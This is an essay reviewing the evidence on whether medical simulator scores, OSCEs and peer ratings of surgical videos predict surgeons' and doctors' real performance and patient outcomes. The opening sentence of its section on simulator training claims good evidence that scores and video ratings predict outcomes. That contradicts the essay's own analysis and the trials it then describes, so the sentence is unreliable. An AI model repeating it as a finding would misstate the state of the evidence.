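Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tested shorter checklists as a remedy in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*. Four clinicians reviewed checklists of about 20 items for six simulated cases and picked the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The team then compared the long and short versions using the scores of 155 fourth-year medical students. Items on the short lists separated strong students from weak ones better, with an average discrimination index of 0.42 against 0.28. Standardized patients also filled in the short lists more accurately. The generalizability of scores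 rose only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that thoroughness items add construct-irrelevant variance, because students can perform them without thinking. All the students were in the same year, so differences in seniority could not have produced these results.

The case against checklists in general is weaker than many medical educators came to believe. Wood and Pugh point out that it rested mainly on the study by Hodges and colleagues, which used only two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years. Examiners' ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. They concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales at most stations. All the participants were residents, so the results don't show whether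 a specialist with 20 years' experience would lose marks for taking shortcuts.

### The case for comparing groups

The best defence of known-groups comparisons is that they can expose a bad test. Cook did not object to running them, and thought them most interesting when they fail to separate groups that should differ, or find a difference where there should be none. The finding by Hodges and colleagues was valuable because it gave medical educators a specific fault to look for, which a successful comparison would not have done.

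Simulator studies contain failures of this kind, though a significant total score can make them easy to miss. In *Construct, Face, and Content Validation on Voxel-Man® Simulator for Otologic Surgical Training*, experts drilled faster than novices on a simulated ear and scored higher overall, but across all the tasks they injured just as many structures. That matters more than their higher score if the aim is to identify safe surgeons. In *Teaching basic trauma*, a study of a hip-surgery simulator, the investigators expected experts to need fewer X-ray images to place a guide wire, but novices took significantly fewer. Experts may check their work more often, in which case a low count is a poor sign of skill.

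Even a good test may fail to separate experts from novices if the sample is too small or the "experts" aren't much better at the task. McAbee notes that few fields have an accepted standard for who counts as an expert. Morse et al. (2025), in *Medical Expertise and Divergent Thinking*, caution that years of experience alone don't guarantee expertise, though people in medicine often equate the two.

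Comparing experts with novices is a more demanding test of validity when the study also includes an intermediate group. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that such a group would have strengthened their study. *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?* included one when it tested a heart-ultrasound simulator. In one case, intermediates clearly beat novices at obtaining the standard views, by 5.7 points, but experienced doctors beat intermediates by only 3.2 points, which could have been chance. In another case the gaps were 5.9 and 3.9 points, and both were statistically significant. The simulator is evidently good at identifying beginners but less dependable at distinguishing intermediates from experienced doctors. A hospital could reasonably use it to decide who needs more practice before scanning patients, but a board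 certifying specialists would want better evidence.

Age, confidence and familiarity with equipment also increase with training, so adding an intermediate group does not remove the confounding. Comparing groups with more similar experience reduces it. *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy*, a review, includes a study in which senior residents outperformed junior residents on every metric. That is more persuasive than outscoring medical students, since both groups were already training in the same specialty. *Identifying Diagnostic Experts* describes a more ambitious attempt to distinguish experts from competent colleagues within a sample of experienced doctors.

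Studies still commonly compare groups with widely different experience. In 2026, *Design and validation of a novel low-cost open paediatric inguinal herniotomy simulator* compared ten surgeons who had each performed more than 100 open operations with 24 people who had performed none. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, published the same year, also used its novices and experienced surgeons to set a cut score, which separated the two groups completely.

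A certifying board usually has to decide which residents finishing the same training are ready to operate alone, rather than tell a consultant from a student. To find out whether a test can support that decision, investigators need to compare people at the same stage of training. They can't use seniority to predict who should score higher, so they need another measure of skill, such as supervisors' ratings or how the residents' patients fare.

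## How good is the published evidence for medical simulators?

Most published studies of simulator tests don't compare the scores with a separate measure of skill. For a 2013 review, David Cook of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2011 and found 417 studies that set out to evaluate a simulation-based assessment. Cook and his co-author Hatala report that only 31% of the studies compared scores with another measure, such as a written exam. Of the 73% that compared experts with novices, nearly half offered no other evidence. Only 39% reported the reliability of the scores.

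### The evidence up to 2011

Cook, Zendejas and colleagues (2013), in *What counts as validity evidence?*, looked more closely at the 217 studies that had evidence from at least two of Messick's five sources. They left out 181 studies with evidence from only one source, and 19 that reported no validity evidence even though their stated aim was to evaluate a test. Their percentages therefore make the field's validity evidence look better than it is.

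Of the 217 studies, 94% reported relations with other variables, but this usually meant that scores rose with training, which is weak evidence of what a test measures. At most 17 studies compared scores with how people treated real patients. Evidence about internal structure, mostly agreement between raters, appeared in 76% of studies, and evidence about content, often from an expert panel, appeared in 63%. Only 20 studies (9%) had evidence on consequences, and 13 (6%) on response process.

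Some of the evidence on consequences was limited. In 14 of the 20 studies, this evidence included a method for setting the pass mark. Two studies examined an anticipated effect on trainees or patients, and none reported an unanticipated one. Cook and colleagues gave no credit to 13 studies that applied a pass mark without reporting its source.

Cook and colleagues counted rater training as evidence of response process only if a study checked whether the training had worked. Many investigators trained their raters, but only one study made this check. In that study, trained observers' scores correlated with each other at 0.43, while an untrained observer's scores had almost no correlation with theirs.

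Most investigators (86%) named the construct their scores were meant to measure, but only 5% said in advance how the scores could inform a decision. Six studies cited the five-source framework, none cited Kane's, and 51 cited no framework.

The studies were also small, with a median of 32 trainees, and only 43 of the 217 involved more than one institution. Nearly a quarter either lost more than half their participants before follow-up or did not report follow-up.

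### Has practice improved?

Investigators have since published many more studies, but there is little sign that these fill the main gaps. In *Gathering Validity Evidence for Surgical Simulation*, Borgersen, Naur and colleagues (2018) found 498 studies of simulation-based assessment in surgery published between January 2008 and July 2017. The number rose from about 30 a year at the start to between 70 and 90 a year in 2014–2016. Most used outdated concepts such as face validity, which is whether a test looks appropriate. Cook and Hatala compare relying on this to judging a car's speed by its colour. Only 6.6% of the studies used Messick's framework. That is about double the 3% in the earlier review, but the two reviews cover different fields and overlapping periods, so the difference may not reflect a trend.

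The old vocabulary was still in use years later. *Reviewing the current state of virtual reality integration in medical education* (2024) covered 69 reviews, 25 of which dealt with validity. The most common type was "construct validity" in the narrow sense of distinguishing experts from novices, which appeared in 14 reviews, although 13 considered whether simulated performance matched real performance. In *A systematic review of simulation-based training tools in plastic surgery*, Abelleyra Lastoria, Rehman and colleagues (2024) rated the simulators in 116 studies against Messick's framework. Every simulator fell short in at least one category, and none had reduced surgical complications or costs.

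Some investigators now organise their work around the five sources without necessarily changing what they measure. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* reports evidence from all five for a test of wrist-fracture surgery. One of its main results is a gap of 4.2 standard deviations between novices and experienced surgeons. Each participant completed only one procedure, so the study can't show whether a surgeon would do equally well on another case.

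### Why the cleft lip figure is so high

*Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* (Jaworski, Ochman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 publications on simulators for an operation that closes a split in an infant's upper lip. It found response-process evidence in 79% of them, compared with 6% in the 2013 review, which looks like a large improvement.

| Source of evidence | 217 simulation studies, to 2011 | 24 cleft lip publications, 2016–2026 |
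|---|---|---|
| Content | 63% | 54% |
| Response process | 6% | 79% |
| Internal structure | 76% | 17% |
| Relations with other variables | 94% | 21% |
| Consequences | 9% | 0% |

Most of the increase in response-process evidence comes from a looser definition. Jaworski and colleagues rated the evidence as limited in 14 of the 19 publications that had any, usually because the investigators had partly standardized how they ran or scored the test. The other five had stronger safeguards, such as blinded raters, standardized scoring from video or formal calibration of raters. Cook and colleagues, however, required evidence that such precautions had worked. By that rule, the 14 would probably not count, and the five would count only if their investigators had checked that the safeguards worked. A figure comparable with the 6% would then be between zero and 21%.

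Precautions alone don't ensure consistent scores. Jaworski and colleagues describe a study in which blinded raters scored videos of simulated repairs by 26 residents and fellows. Agreement between raters was 0.62 on a scale written for the operation but only 0.22 on a general scale of surgical technique. Only four of the 24 publications had evidence of this kind, so for at least 15 of the 19 credited with response-process evidence, a reader can't tell whether standardization produced consistent scores.

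The looser definition used by Jaworski and colleagues has a precedent in Cook and Hatala's own 2016 guide, which lists rater training and quality control as examples of response-process evidence without requiring proof that they worked. *Current status of simulation-based training tools in general surgery* (2022) shows a similar pattern, with 48 models or courses getting the top rating for response process but only five getting it for internal structure. Reviewers also find the category hard to apply. The two who rated the 24 cleft lip publications initially disagreed about response process in six of them.

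The low percentages for cleft lip don't prove that research has got worse, either, because the 2013 review included only evaluations of tests with at least two sources of evidence. Many of the cleft lip publications were about teaching, and 14 measured only trainees' reactions and self-reported learning. Still, none of the 24 had any evidence on consequences.

Investigators can study response process directly. For example, *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* analysed what doctors did during simulated trauma cases to see whether their actions matched the skill the test was meant to measure.

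### The usual faults

Investigators often recruit whoever is available at their own hospital, so their samples tend to be small and unrepresentative. If a study of 32 trainees finds a correlation of 0.3 between simulator scores and ward ratings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.59. Jaworski and colleagues judged the sample representative in only one of nine non-randomized studies. They also found that two publications reported on the same 26 trainees, so counting papers can overstate the amount of independent evidence.

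Raters who know a candidate's seniority can unintentionally create the expected result. An examiner may see a consultant's pause as careful thought and a student's as hesitation. Video makes this bias easier to prevent, and the AneurysmBox investigators used it to hide the surgeons' identities. But in two of the four randomized trials in the cleft lip review, the investigators either did not blind the assessors or did not report clearly whether they had.

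Another common fault is to call a simulator "validated", as if the matter were settled. Cook and Hatala object that the word means only that someone has collected evidence, whether or not it was favourable, and doesn't specify what use the evidence supports. The Ontario paramedic exam, for example, went through a thorough validation study, but the results did not support the claim that the exam predicts errors with patients.

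The label also encourages people to borrow evidence from other settings. Cook and Hatala accept that educators have to rely on earlier studies when choosing a test, but that evidence strictly applies only to the original purpose, setting and group. A reliability figure from a mixed group of students and surgeons will probably be too high for a hospital's final-year residents. Pass marks may not transfer well either, yet three studies in the 2013 review used one from elsewhere without checking it in the new setting.

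### Why the faults persist

Cook and Hatala suspect that convenience is part of the reason. Cook and colleagues also thought that many investigators had not heard of the five-source framework.

Evidence on any one test also accumulates slowly, because most investigators create a new test instead of studying an existing one. Cook and Hatala acknowledge the incentives to create new tests, but would prefer researchers to pool their efforts on a few promising ones. Jaworski and colleagues add that developers who evaluate their own simulators may judge them too favourably, and that journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

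### A stronger design

Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, avoided several of these faults in a small pilot at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland. Following Cook and Hatala's guide, they began by defining the construct as enough operative skill to work safely as an independent general surgeon. They also specified the decision that the scores would inform, alongside other assessments, which was whether a trainee was ready for the next stage of training or for independent practice.

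The team chose the operations from a list that surgical trainers had agreed on in an earlier study. Thirteen trainees, six junior and seven senior, each spent 15 minutes at eight stations, some using virtual reality and others physical models. The examiners were consultants trained in scoring. The organisers didn't tell them the trainees' level, but Ireland is small enough that some examiners may have recognised trainees. Toale and colleagues had modified an existing checklist, so they gathered new evidence on their version instead of relying on studies of the original.

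Senior trainees averaged 58 points and juniors 45, and scores correlated at 0.74 with year of training. At the two stations with a second examiner, reliability between raters was 0.77.

The team put the whole exam's reliability at 0.7 and estimated that it would need 14 stations to exceed 0.8, the usual standard for high-stakes decisions. But putting their published variance figures into the formula they give yields a reliability of about 0.83 with only eight stations. These numbers can't all be right, which matters to anyone deciding how long the exam should be.

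All seven seniors and two of the six juniors passed overall. But only four of the 13 candidates passed the emergency laparotomy station, where they had to open the abdomen and deal with an injured liver, so at least five of the nine who passed the exam failed that station. Toale and colleagues suggest that it may be better to require a pass at every station, which only one candidate achieved.

The pilot cost an estimated €12,985, or about €1,000 per trainee, which helps explain why few teams run similar pilots. Toale and colleagues say their results do not yet justify using the exam for high-stakes decisions. To support their intended decision, they would need many more trainees at the same stage and a comparison of exam scores with blinded ratings of the trainees' operations on real patients.

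## Do simulator scores and ratings of surgical videos predict patient outcomes?

A hospital that uses a simulator test to protect patients assumes that people who score well on the simulator also perform well in the operating room, and that patients fare better when their surgeon performs well. Researchers usually study these two assumptions separately, with different participants and measures, so good evidence for one does not show that the other is true.

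### From the simulator to the operating room

Brydges and colleagues (2015) pooled studies that compared simulator scores with clinical performance and patient outcomes. Their search ran to February 2013 and found 33 studies with 1,203 participants, mostly doctors in postgraduate training. Simulator scores correlated at 0.51 with how participants treated patients (27 studies) and at 0.44 with how long they took (seven studies). The correlation with patient outcomes was 0.24, based on only five studies, and the true value could plausibly lie between −0.02 and 0.47.

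At a correlation of 0.24, only about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on the simulator would also be in the top half for patient outcomes. Brydges and colleagues concluded that some well-studied simulator tests could replace workplace assessment for certain procedures. The correlation of 0.51 gives their conclusion some support, but the evidence on patient outcomes is too limited to support a claim that simulator scores predict complications. The Ontario paramedic study, which found almost no correlation between exam scores and errors with patients, came out two years later. Including it would probably have lowered the average.

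The laparoscopic surgery exam FLS has some of the strongest results of any single exam. *Validity evidence for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) program* (Zendejas, Ruparel and Cook, 2015) reviewed 23 studies with 1,280 participants. In two of the studies, exam scores correlated at 0.77 and 0.81 with ratings of the same people removing a patient's gallbladder. The correlation with supervisors' grades was lower, at 0.51.

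Both gallbladder studies tested residents together with more senior surgeons, which probably inflated the correlations by widening the range of scores (range enhancement). If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of *r* in a mixed group becomes *kr*/√(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²) in a narrower group, where *k* is the narrower group's spread of scores divided by the mixed group's. For example, if *r* is 0.79 and scores among residents finishing their training spread half as widely, the correlation among those residents is about 0.54. FLS would still be a useful predictor of operating performance, about as good as the average in the review by Brydges and colleagues.

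A more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily predict surgical performance better. In *Do fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery (FLS) and LapVR evaluation metrics predict intra-operative performance?*, Steigerwald had 26 people perform the FLS tasks (which use plastic pegs and a box), exercises on a virtual-reality simulator, and a real gallbladder operation. FLS scores predicted performance in the operation, while the results for the virtual-reality simulator were inconclusive.

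### Do surgeons with the FLS certificate injure fewer patients?

The FLS programme is meant to reduce complications, but Zendejas and colleagues found no study that had tested the exam's effects on trainees or patients. They also questioned the most expensive of the exam's five tasks, tying off tissue with a loop, because several studies had found that it did not separate experienced people from beginners. In *An argument-based validation study of the fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery (FLS) program*, Wagner, Gomez-Garibello and colleagues (2023) set out the claims behind the exam in the way Kane recommends, and found evidence for the claims and for some of the rebuttals.

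*Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (Schwaitzberg, Scott and colleagues, 2014) used insurance claims for 53,632 gallbladder removals in 2009 and 2010 to study bile duct injuries, a rare and serious complication. The result at first seems alarming because surgeons with the FLS certificate had an injury rate of 0.47%, against 0.14% for surgeons without it.

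The higher injury rate among certified surgeons is not good evidence against the exam. The certified surgeons had been in practice for an average of 6 years and the others for 21, so most of the others had probably qualified before the certificate existed. The study therefore compared younger surgeons with older ones, rather than surgeons who passed the exam with surgeons who failed it. The higher rate also rests on only eight injuries, among 441 surgeons who performed about four of the operations each, and the exam doesn't teach surgeons how to avoid this particular injury. The study does rule out the idea that the certificate makes a new surgeon as safe as an experienced one.

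A better study would follow surgeons of similar experience and compare their exam scores with their patients' outcomes. Comparing surgeons who passed with those who failed would be harder because 88% of candidates passed in the exam's early years, according to *Trends and results of the first 5 years* (2011).

### The Michigan gastric bypass study

Some studies use videos of real operations instead of a simulator. Surgeons rate a video of a colleague operating, and researchers compare the ratings with the results of that colleague's patients. The best-known example comes from Michigan, where hospitals that perform weight-loss (bariatric) surgery record their results in a shared registry.

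Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons for one video each of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, which makes a small pouch from the stomach and joins it to the small intestine. The surgeons chose their own videos and were supposed to pick a typical case. At least ten other bariatric surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who had operated. *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy*, which used the same kind of scale, lists its items as gentleness, time and motion, instrument handling, flow of the operation, exposure of the tissue, and a summary score.

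The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues compared these ratings with outcomes for 10,343 patients in the registry, adjusting complication rates for how ill the patients were. Outside auditors check the registry's data.

| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
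| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The difference in complications is large, roughly one extra complication for every 11 patients. The raters could have produced it by favouring surgeons with good reputations only if they recognised the surgeons from the video. Deaths are a weaker basis for comparison because they were rare. The two rates are equivalent to six or seven deaths per 2,500 patients and one death per 2,500.

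Birkmeyer and colleagues called their findings preliminary. In a letter to the journal, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) doubted that the findings would hold for other kinds of surgery, because surgeons perform this bypass in a fairly standard way. The Michigan researchers later tested other outcomes and another operation.

### Where the Michigan ratings stopped predicting

Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, followed up 3,631 bypass patients a year after surgery. Surgeons' ratings did not predict how much weight their patients lost. Patients of the top-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, and patients of the bottom-rated surgeons 68.5%. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how many patients had recovered from sleep apnoea, high blood pressure or high blood lipids. Diabetes resolved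 in more of the bottom-rated surgeons' patients (78.8%) than the top-rated surgeons' patients (72.8%).

The diabetes result had a *p*-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in a hundred comparisons. Even so, the gap is more likely to be an oddity of comparing five surgeons with five others than a sign that less skilled surgeons are better at curing diabetes. The difference in deaths in the original study had the same *p*-value, so it deserves some of the same caution. The evidence for a difference in complications was much stronger.

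*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether skill in one operation carries over to another. It compared 20 surgeons' ratings on gastric bypass with their patients' outcomes after sleeve gastrectomy. In a sleeve gastrectomy, the surgeon staples off and removes most of the stomach but, unlike in a bypass, does not join what remains to the intestine. Complication rates did not differ meaningfully, at 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. Repeat operations, readmissions and emergency visits were also unrelated to the ratings, though top-rated surgeons operated faster.

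Ratings of sleeve operation videos also did not predict the overall complication rate for that operation. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, collected new videos from 25 surgeons because the earlier ratings might have failed by coming from a different operation. The correlation was 0.21, with better-rated surgeons tending to have more complications, though chance could easily explain this. With 25 surgeons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.56, so a strong link between higher ratings and fewer complications, like the one for bypass, looks unlikely.

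Some complications were less common among the top-rated surgeons' patients than among the bottom-rated surgeons' patients. Bleeding occurred in 0.85% against 1.27%, and repeat operations in 0.24% against 0.92%. These are the problems one would most expect good technique to prevent. However, 83% of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the staple line and none of the bottom-rated surgeons did, so the choice of method, rather than dexterity, may explain part of the difference.

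In a fourth follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020), the 25 surgeons also rated their own sleeve videos. The six who most overrated themselves had about the same sleeve complication rate as the six who did so least, but their bypass patients had more leaks (0.65% against 0.27%). Varban and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of poor self-awareness, but the overraters also had lower peer ratings (2.98 against 3.79), so they may simply have been less skilled.

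The Michigan studies are consistent with each other if technique matters most where an operation leaves little room for error. A badly sewn join between stomach and intestine can leak within days. The sleeve operation has no such join, and how much weight a patient loses over a year depends on many things besides the surgeon's technique. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and none of the Michigan studies was designed to test it.

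### Colon and kidney surgery

Stulberg and colleagues (2020) did a similar study in Illinois. Seventeen surgeons each submitted a video of a laparoscopic operation to remove the right side of the colon, and at least ten peers and two experts rated it. Complication rates after colon surgery were 15.5% for the most skilled group and 20.6% for the least skilled. Ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates.

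That 26% refers to variation between surgeons' average complication rates, so it doesn't mean that skill determines a quarter of a patient's risk. The surgeons' adjusted rates had a standard deviation of only 3.2 percentage points around an average of 18%. On a rough calculation, differences between surgeons account for less than 1% of the variation in which patients have a complication, and rated skill accounts for about a quarter of that. The rest of the variation between patients comes from their own health, the care they receive on the ward, and luck.

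The estimate is also very imprecise. Ratings and complication rates had a rank correlation of −0.54, but with 17 surgeons, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. Skill might therefore account for anywhere from 1% to nearly two-thirds of the variation in complication rates.

It is more worrying that the four lowest-rated surgeons had performed only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations, against 642 for the five highest-rated. Five complications in 26 operations would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 38%. Stulberg and colleagues adjusted for the small numbers by pulling each surgeon's estimated rate towards the average, which is good practice but makes the 20.6% depend heavily on the statistical model. The result for all types of surgery is more reliable, since the lowest-rated surgeons had performed 505 of those operations. In that analysis,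 complication rates were 9.4% for the lowest-rated group and 6.9% for the highest.

Stulberg and colleagues also ran a check that the first Michigan study did not report. If ratings measure technical skill, they should predict complications that depend on technique, such as bleeding or a wound reopening, better than complications that don't. As expected, the correlation was stronger for complications that depend on technique (−0.51) than for the others (−0.20), but with so few surgeons, the difference could be due to chance.

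In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) studied ten Michigan urologists who used a surgical robot to remove kidney tumours from 569 patients. Peers rated video clips of six steps in the operation. For each extra point on the five-point scale, the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue was 8.2 percentage points lower, and the readmission rate was 5.7 points lower. Heavy bleeding, long hospital stays and emergency visits were also less common among patients of higher-rated surgeons.

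One of the six outcomes was worse for patients of surgeons with higher skill scores. Surgeons clamp the kidney's blood supply while they cut, and a long clamping time can harm the kidney. Each extra point of skill was associated with a 9.4-percentage-point rise in the share of patients clamped for more than 30 minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest that better surgeons get harder cases. That may be right, but they had already adjusted for tumour size and complexity (a standard complexity score was missing for 181 of the 569 patients). If referrals still distort this outcome, they could distort the other five too.

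Wang and colleagues report margins of error that look too small for a study of ten surgeons. They estimate that each extra point of skill goes with 11.4 more of these operations a year, give or take 1.4. With only ten surgeons, a margin that small would require workload to rise with skill in an almost perfectly straight line, which the reported spread of workloads rules out. The analysis probably counted each patient as separate evidence about skill.

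In the newest study, *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) found that video-based ratings of complex robotic operations on the upper digestive tract, liver and pancreas did not predict patient outcomes. Because these operations are difficult, the result counts against the idea that ratings predict outcomes whenever the surgery is hard enough.

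### Does better technique cause the better results?

If a hospital coached its lowest-rated surgeons until their videos looked as good as those of the best, complications might not fall, because the link between ratings and outcomes could be due to how often surgeons operate. In the 2016 Michigan study of sleeve surgery, the top-rated surgeons performed 240 bariatric operations a year and the bottom-rated surgeons performed 105. Highly rated surgeons also operated far more often in Illinois and in the kidney study.

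Surgeons might become skilled by operating often, in which case good technique would still be the reason their patients have fewer complications. But a surgeon who operates often probably also has a practised team, nurses who spot trouble early, and experience in deciding which patients to turn away. These advantages don't show in a video, and they could reduce complications even if the surgeon's technique were ordinary. Years of experience are a less likely explanation in Michigan, because surgeons in the top and bottom quarters had both been practising for an average of 11 years.

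To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare surgeons with different ratings but similar workloads, preferably within the same hospital. A study of 10 or 20 surgeons is too small for that. Adding patients doesn't solve the problem, because 10,000 patients treated by 20 surgeons still provide only 20 examples of surgical skill.

The cause matters less for prediction. A patient choosing a surgeon benefits from a rating that predicts complications, whether it reflects the surgeon's technique or the quality of the surgeon's team. But a board that wants to use ratings to certify people, or a hospital that wants to pay for coaching, needs evidence that better technique reduces complications.

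Noise in complication rates and ratings, by contrast, tends to hide real relationships. Averaging ten raters' scores removes most of the effect of their disagreement, but one video can't show how much a surgeon varies between operations, and surgeons who choose their own video may send their best. In five of the 17 Illinois videos, the surgeon who submitted the video was not the main operator. The null results for sleeve surgery therefore don't prove that skill is irrelevant to its outcomes, particularly because serious complications were rare.

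Some researchers rate an operation and follow the same patient, rather than relying on averages for each surgeon. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study of 61 stomach operations in which a low technical score was associated with about six times the odds of a major complication, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 26. In a study of 175 rectal operations, patients whose surgeons made more errors on video had more early complications. These designs link the technique in each operation to that patient's outcome, but a patient who is hard to operate on can make the technique look worse and also be more likely to have complications.

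The evidence also comes from a narrow range of surgery. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, found only 12 articles that compared ratings with clinical outcomes, eight of them in bariatric surgery.

Simulator scores correlate with operating skill (0.51 in Brydges and colleagues), and operating skill correlates with patient outcomes (0.54 in Stulberg and colleagues, with the sign reversed so that higher means safer), but these two findings alone don't show that simulator scores predict outcomes. If simulator scores are related to outcomes only through operating skill, the correlations multiply to give 0.28, close to the 0.24 that Brydges and colleagues found directly. Without that assumption, the correlation between simulator scores and outcomes could mathematically be anything from about −0.45 to almost 1.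 The agreement between 0.28 and 0.24 is encouraging, but a board that wants to rely on the whole chain from simulator scores to outcomes needs studies that follow the same people from the simulator to their patients.

### Ratings by computer

Getting ten surgeons to watch every video is slow, so researchers have trained AI systems to do the rating. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes one that judges how well surgeons handle and drive a needle in real robotic operations. The researchers trained it on videos from one American hospital and tested it on videos from that hospital, another American hospital and one in Germany. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen skilled clip above an unskilled one ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. Its performance at the new hospitals held up well for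 needle handling, but for needle driving it fell from 0.82 to 0.72 at one of them.

Most AI systems for assessing surgical skill have had easier tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a systematic review from November 2025, covers 37 studies of AI for skill assessment and training. Only about five used real operations, and three tested a system on data from outside the hospital that built it. *Advancing Genitourinary Cancer Surgery*, a review from May 2026, describes a system that matched expert ratings with up to 100% accuracy on videos from 11 surgeons.

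An automated system that reproduces expert ratings perfectly will predict complications only as well as those ratings do, and for sleeve surgery the ratings did not predict the overall complication rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a review from August 2026, also warns that camera angle, equipment, the patient's build or a surgeon's preferred style could influence an automated score, and that high accuracy in the laboratory doesn't justify using such a score to certify surgeons.

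The main advantage of automated rating is that it could cover every operation a surgeon performs. If a score from one operation has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.87, so averaging would remove much of the noise in a score from a single video. With data from enough surgeons, researchers could also train a system directly on patient outcomes instead of using human ratings as a proxy.

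### Does simulator training help patients?

The claim that simulator training works is separate from the claim that simulator tests are valid, though people often use the first to defend the second. High scorers might operate better because the scores reflect a steadiness of hand they already had, even if practice on the simulator improves only the score. Or training might make everyone equally safer, and then the scores at the end would predict nothing. Trials of training are still indirect evidence about whether a test is valid. If residents randomly assigned to simulator practice later operate better on patients, the simulator and the operating room must require some of the same skills.

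There is good evidence that simulator scores and ratings of surgical videos predict patient outcomes. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) pooled 30 randomized trials with 1,247 participants and excluded studies that measured performance only on the simulator. Trainees who had practised on simulators scored 0.82 standard deviations higher for surgical skill than those who had traditional teaching, and they operated faster. Cheap box trainers worked about as well as virtual reality. But only three trials reported complications or blood loss.

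Researchers disagree about how much simulator training benefits patients. Cook and colleagues (2011) pooled studies across the health professions and found moderate benefits for patients compared with no training, which is an easy standard to beat. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, argue that under the right conditions the gains from training carry over to patient care and public health. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a September 2026 analysis, is more cautious. It reports that team training in obstetrics has been associated with fewer nerve injuries to babies during birth, though the reduction was not always statistically significant, and that most studies of patient outcomes are small and come from a single site.

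Small trials are unlikely to answer this question. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the complication rate from 10% to 8%. In practice it would need more, because patients who share a surgeon tend to have similar results.

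## Do structured clinical exams predict how doctors practise?

Outside surgery, doctors work mostly in consultations, where they ask questions, examine the patient and explain what to do. The OSCE tests this work in short stations, and exam boards combine the marks in different ways. *Are the General Medical Council's Tests of Competence fair* describes a British test in which trained general practitioners mark each of 12 stations out of 40. The marks add up to a total out of 480, so a high mark at one station can offset a low mark at another.

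The United States had a stricter rule in Step 2 Clinical Skills, its national exam until 2020. Candidates had to pass the clinical, communication and English parts separately, so a high communication score could not make up for a low clinical one. According to *Making the grade*, candidates saw 12 standardized patients, who filled in checklists on the candidate's questions, physical examination and communication, and judged their spoken English. Doctors marked the written notes.

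### Why an OSCE needs many stations

A doctor may know what to ask a man with chest pain and then handle a teenager's questions about contraception badly. Medical educators call this unevenness case specificity, and in the Ontario paramedic exam it affected ratings more than stable differences between candidates did. The actors can add to the variation. Dupre and Naik (2021), in *The role of simulation in high-stakes assessment*, point out that people who have to act angry or grieving all day get tired, and that in a large exam several actors play the same role at once.

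Averaging over many stations makes scores more reliable because a candidate's luck with particular cases tends to even out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an exam with *k* stations as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one station. It assumes that all the stations measure the same ability equally well. If *r* is 0.15, ten stations give 1.5/2.35, or about 0.64, and twenty give 3/3.85, or about 0.78. After that, each extra station adds little, and reaching 0.90 would take 51 stations, or more than eight hours of testing at ten minutes per station.

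Canada's national clinical exam in the 1990s was close to this example. It had 20 cases and an average reliability of 0.77, which implies about 0.14 for a single case. But examiners assessed communication in only three or four of the cases, and the communication score had a reliability of 0.41.

### Exam scores and later complaints

The strongest evidence that an OSCE predicts later practice comes from this Canadian exam. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and were then licensed in Ontario or Quebec. It counted complaints to the provincial regulators until March 2005, an average of 6.5 years of practice per doctor. The regulators received 1,116 complaints and, after investigating them, retained 696 as valid. About one doctor in six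 (17.1%) had at least one retained complaint.

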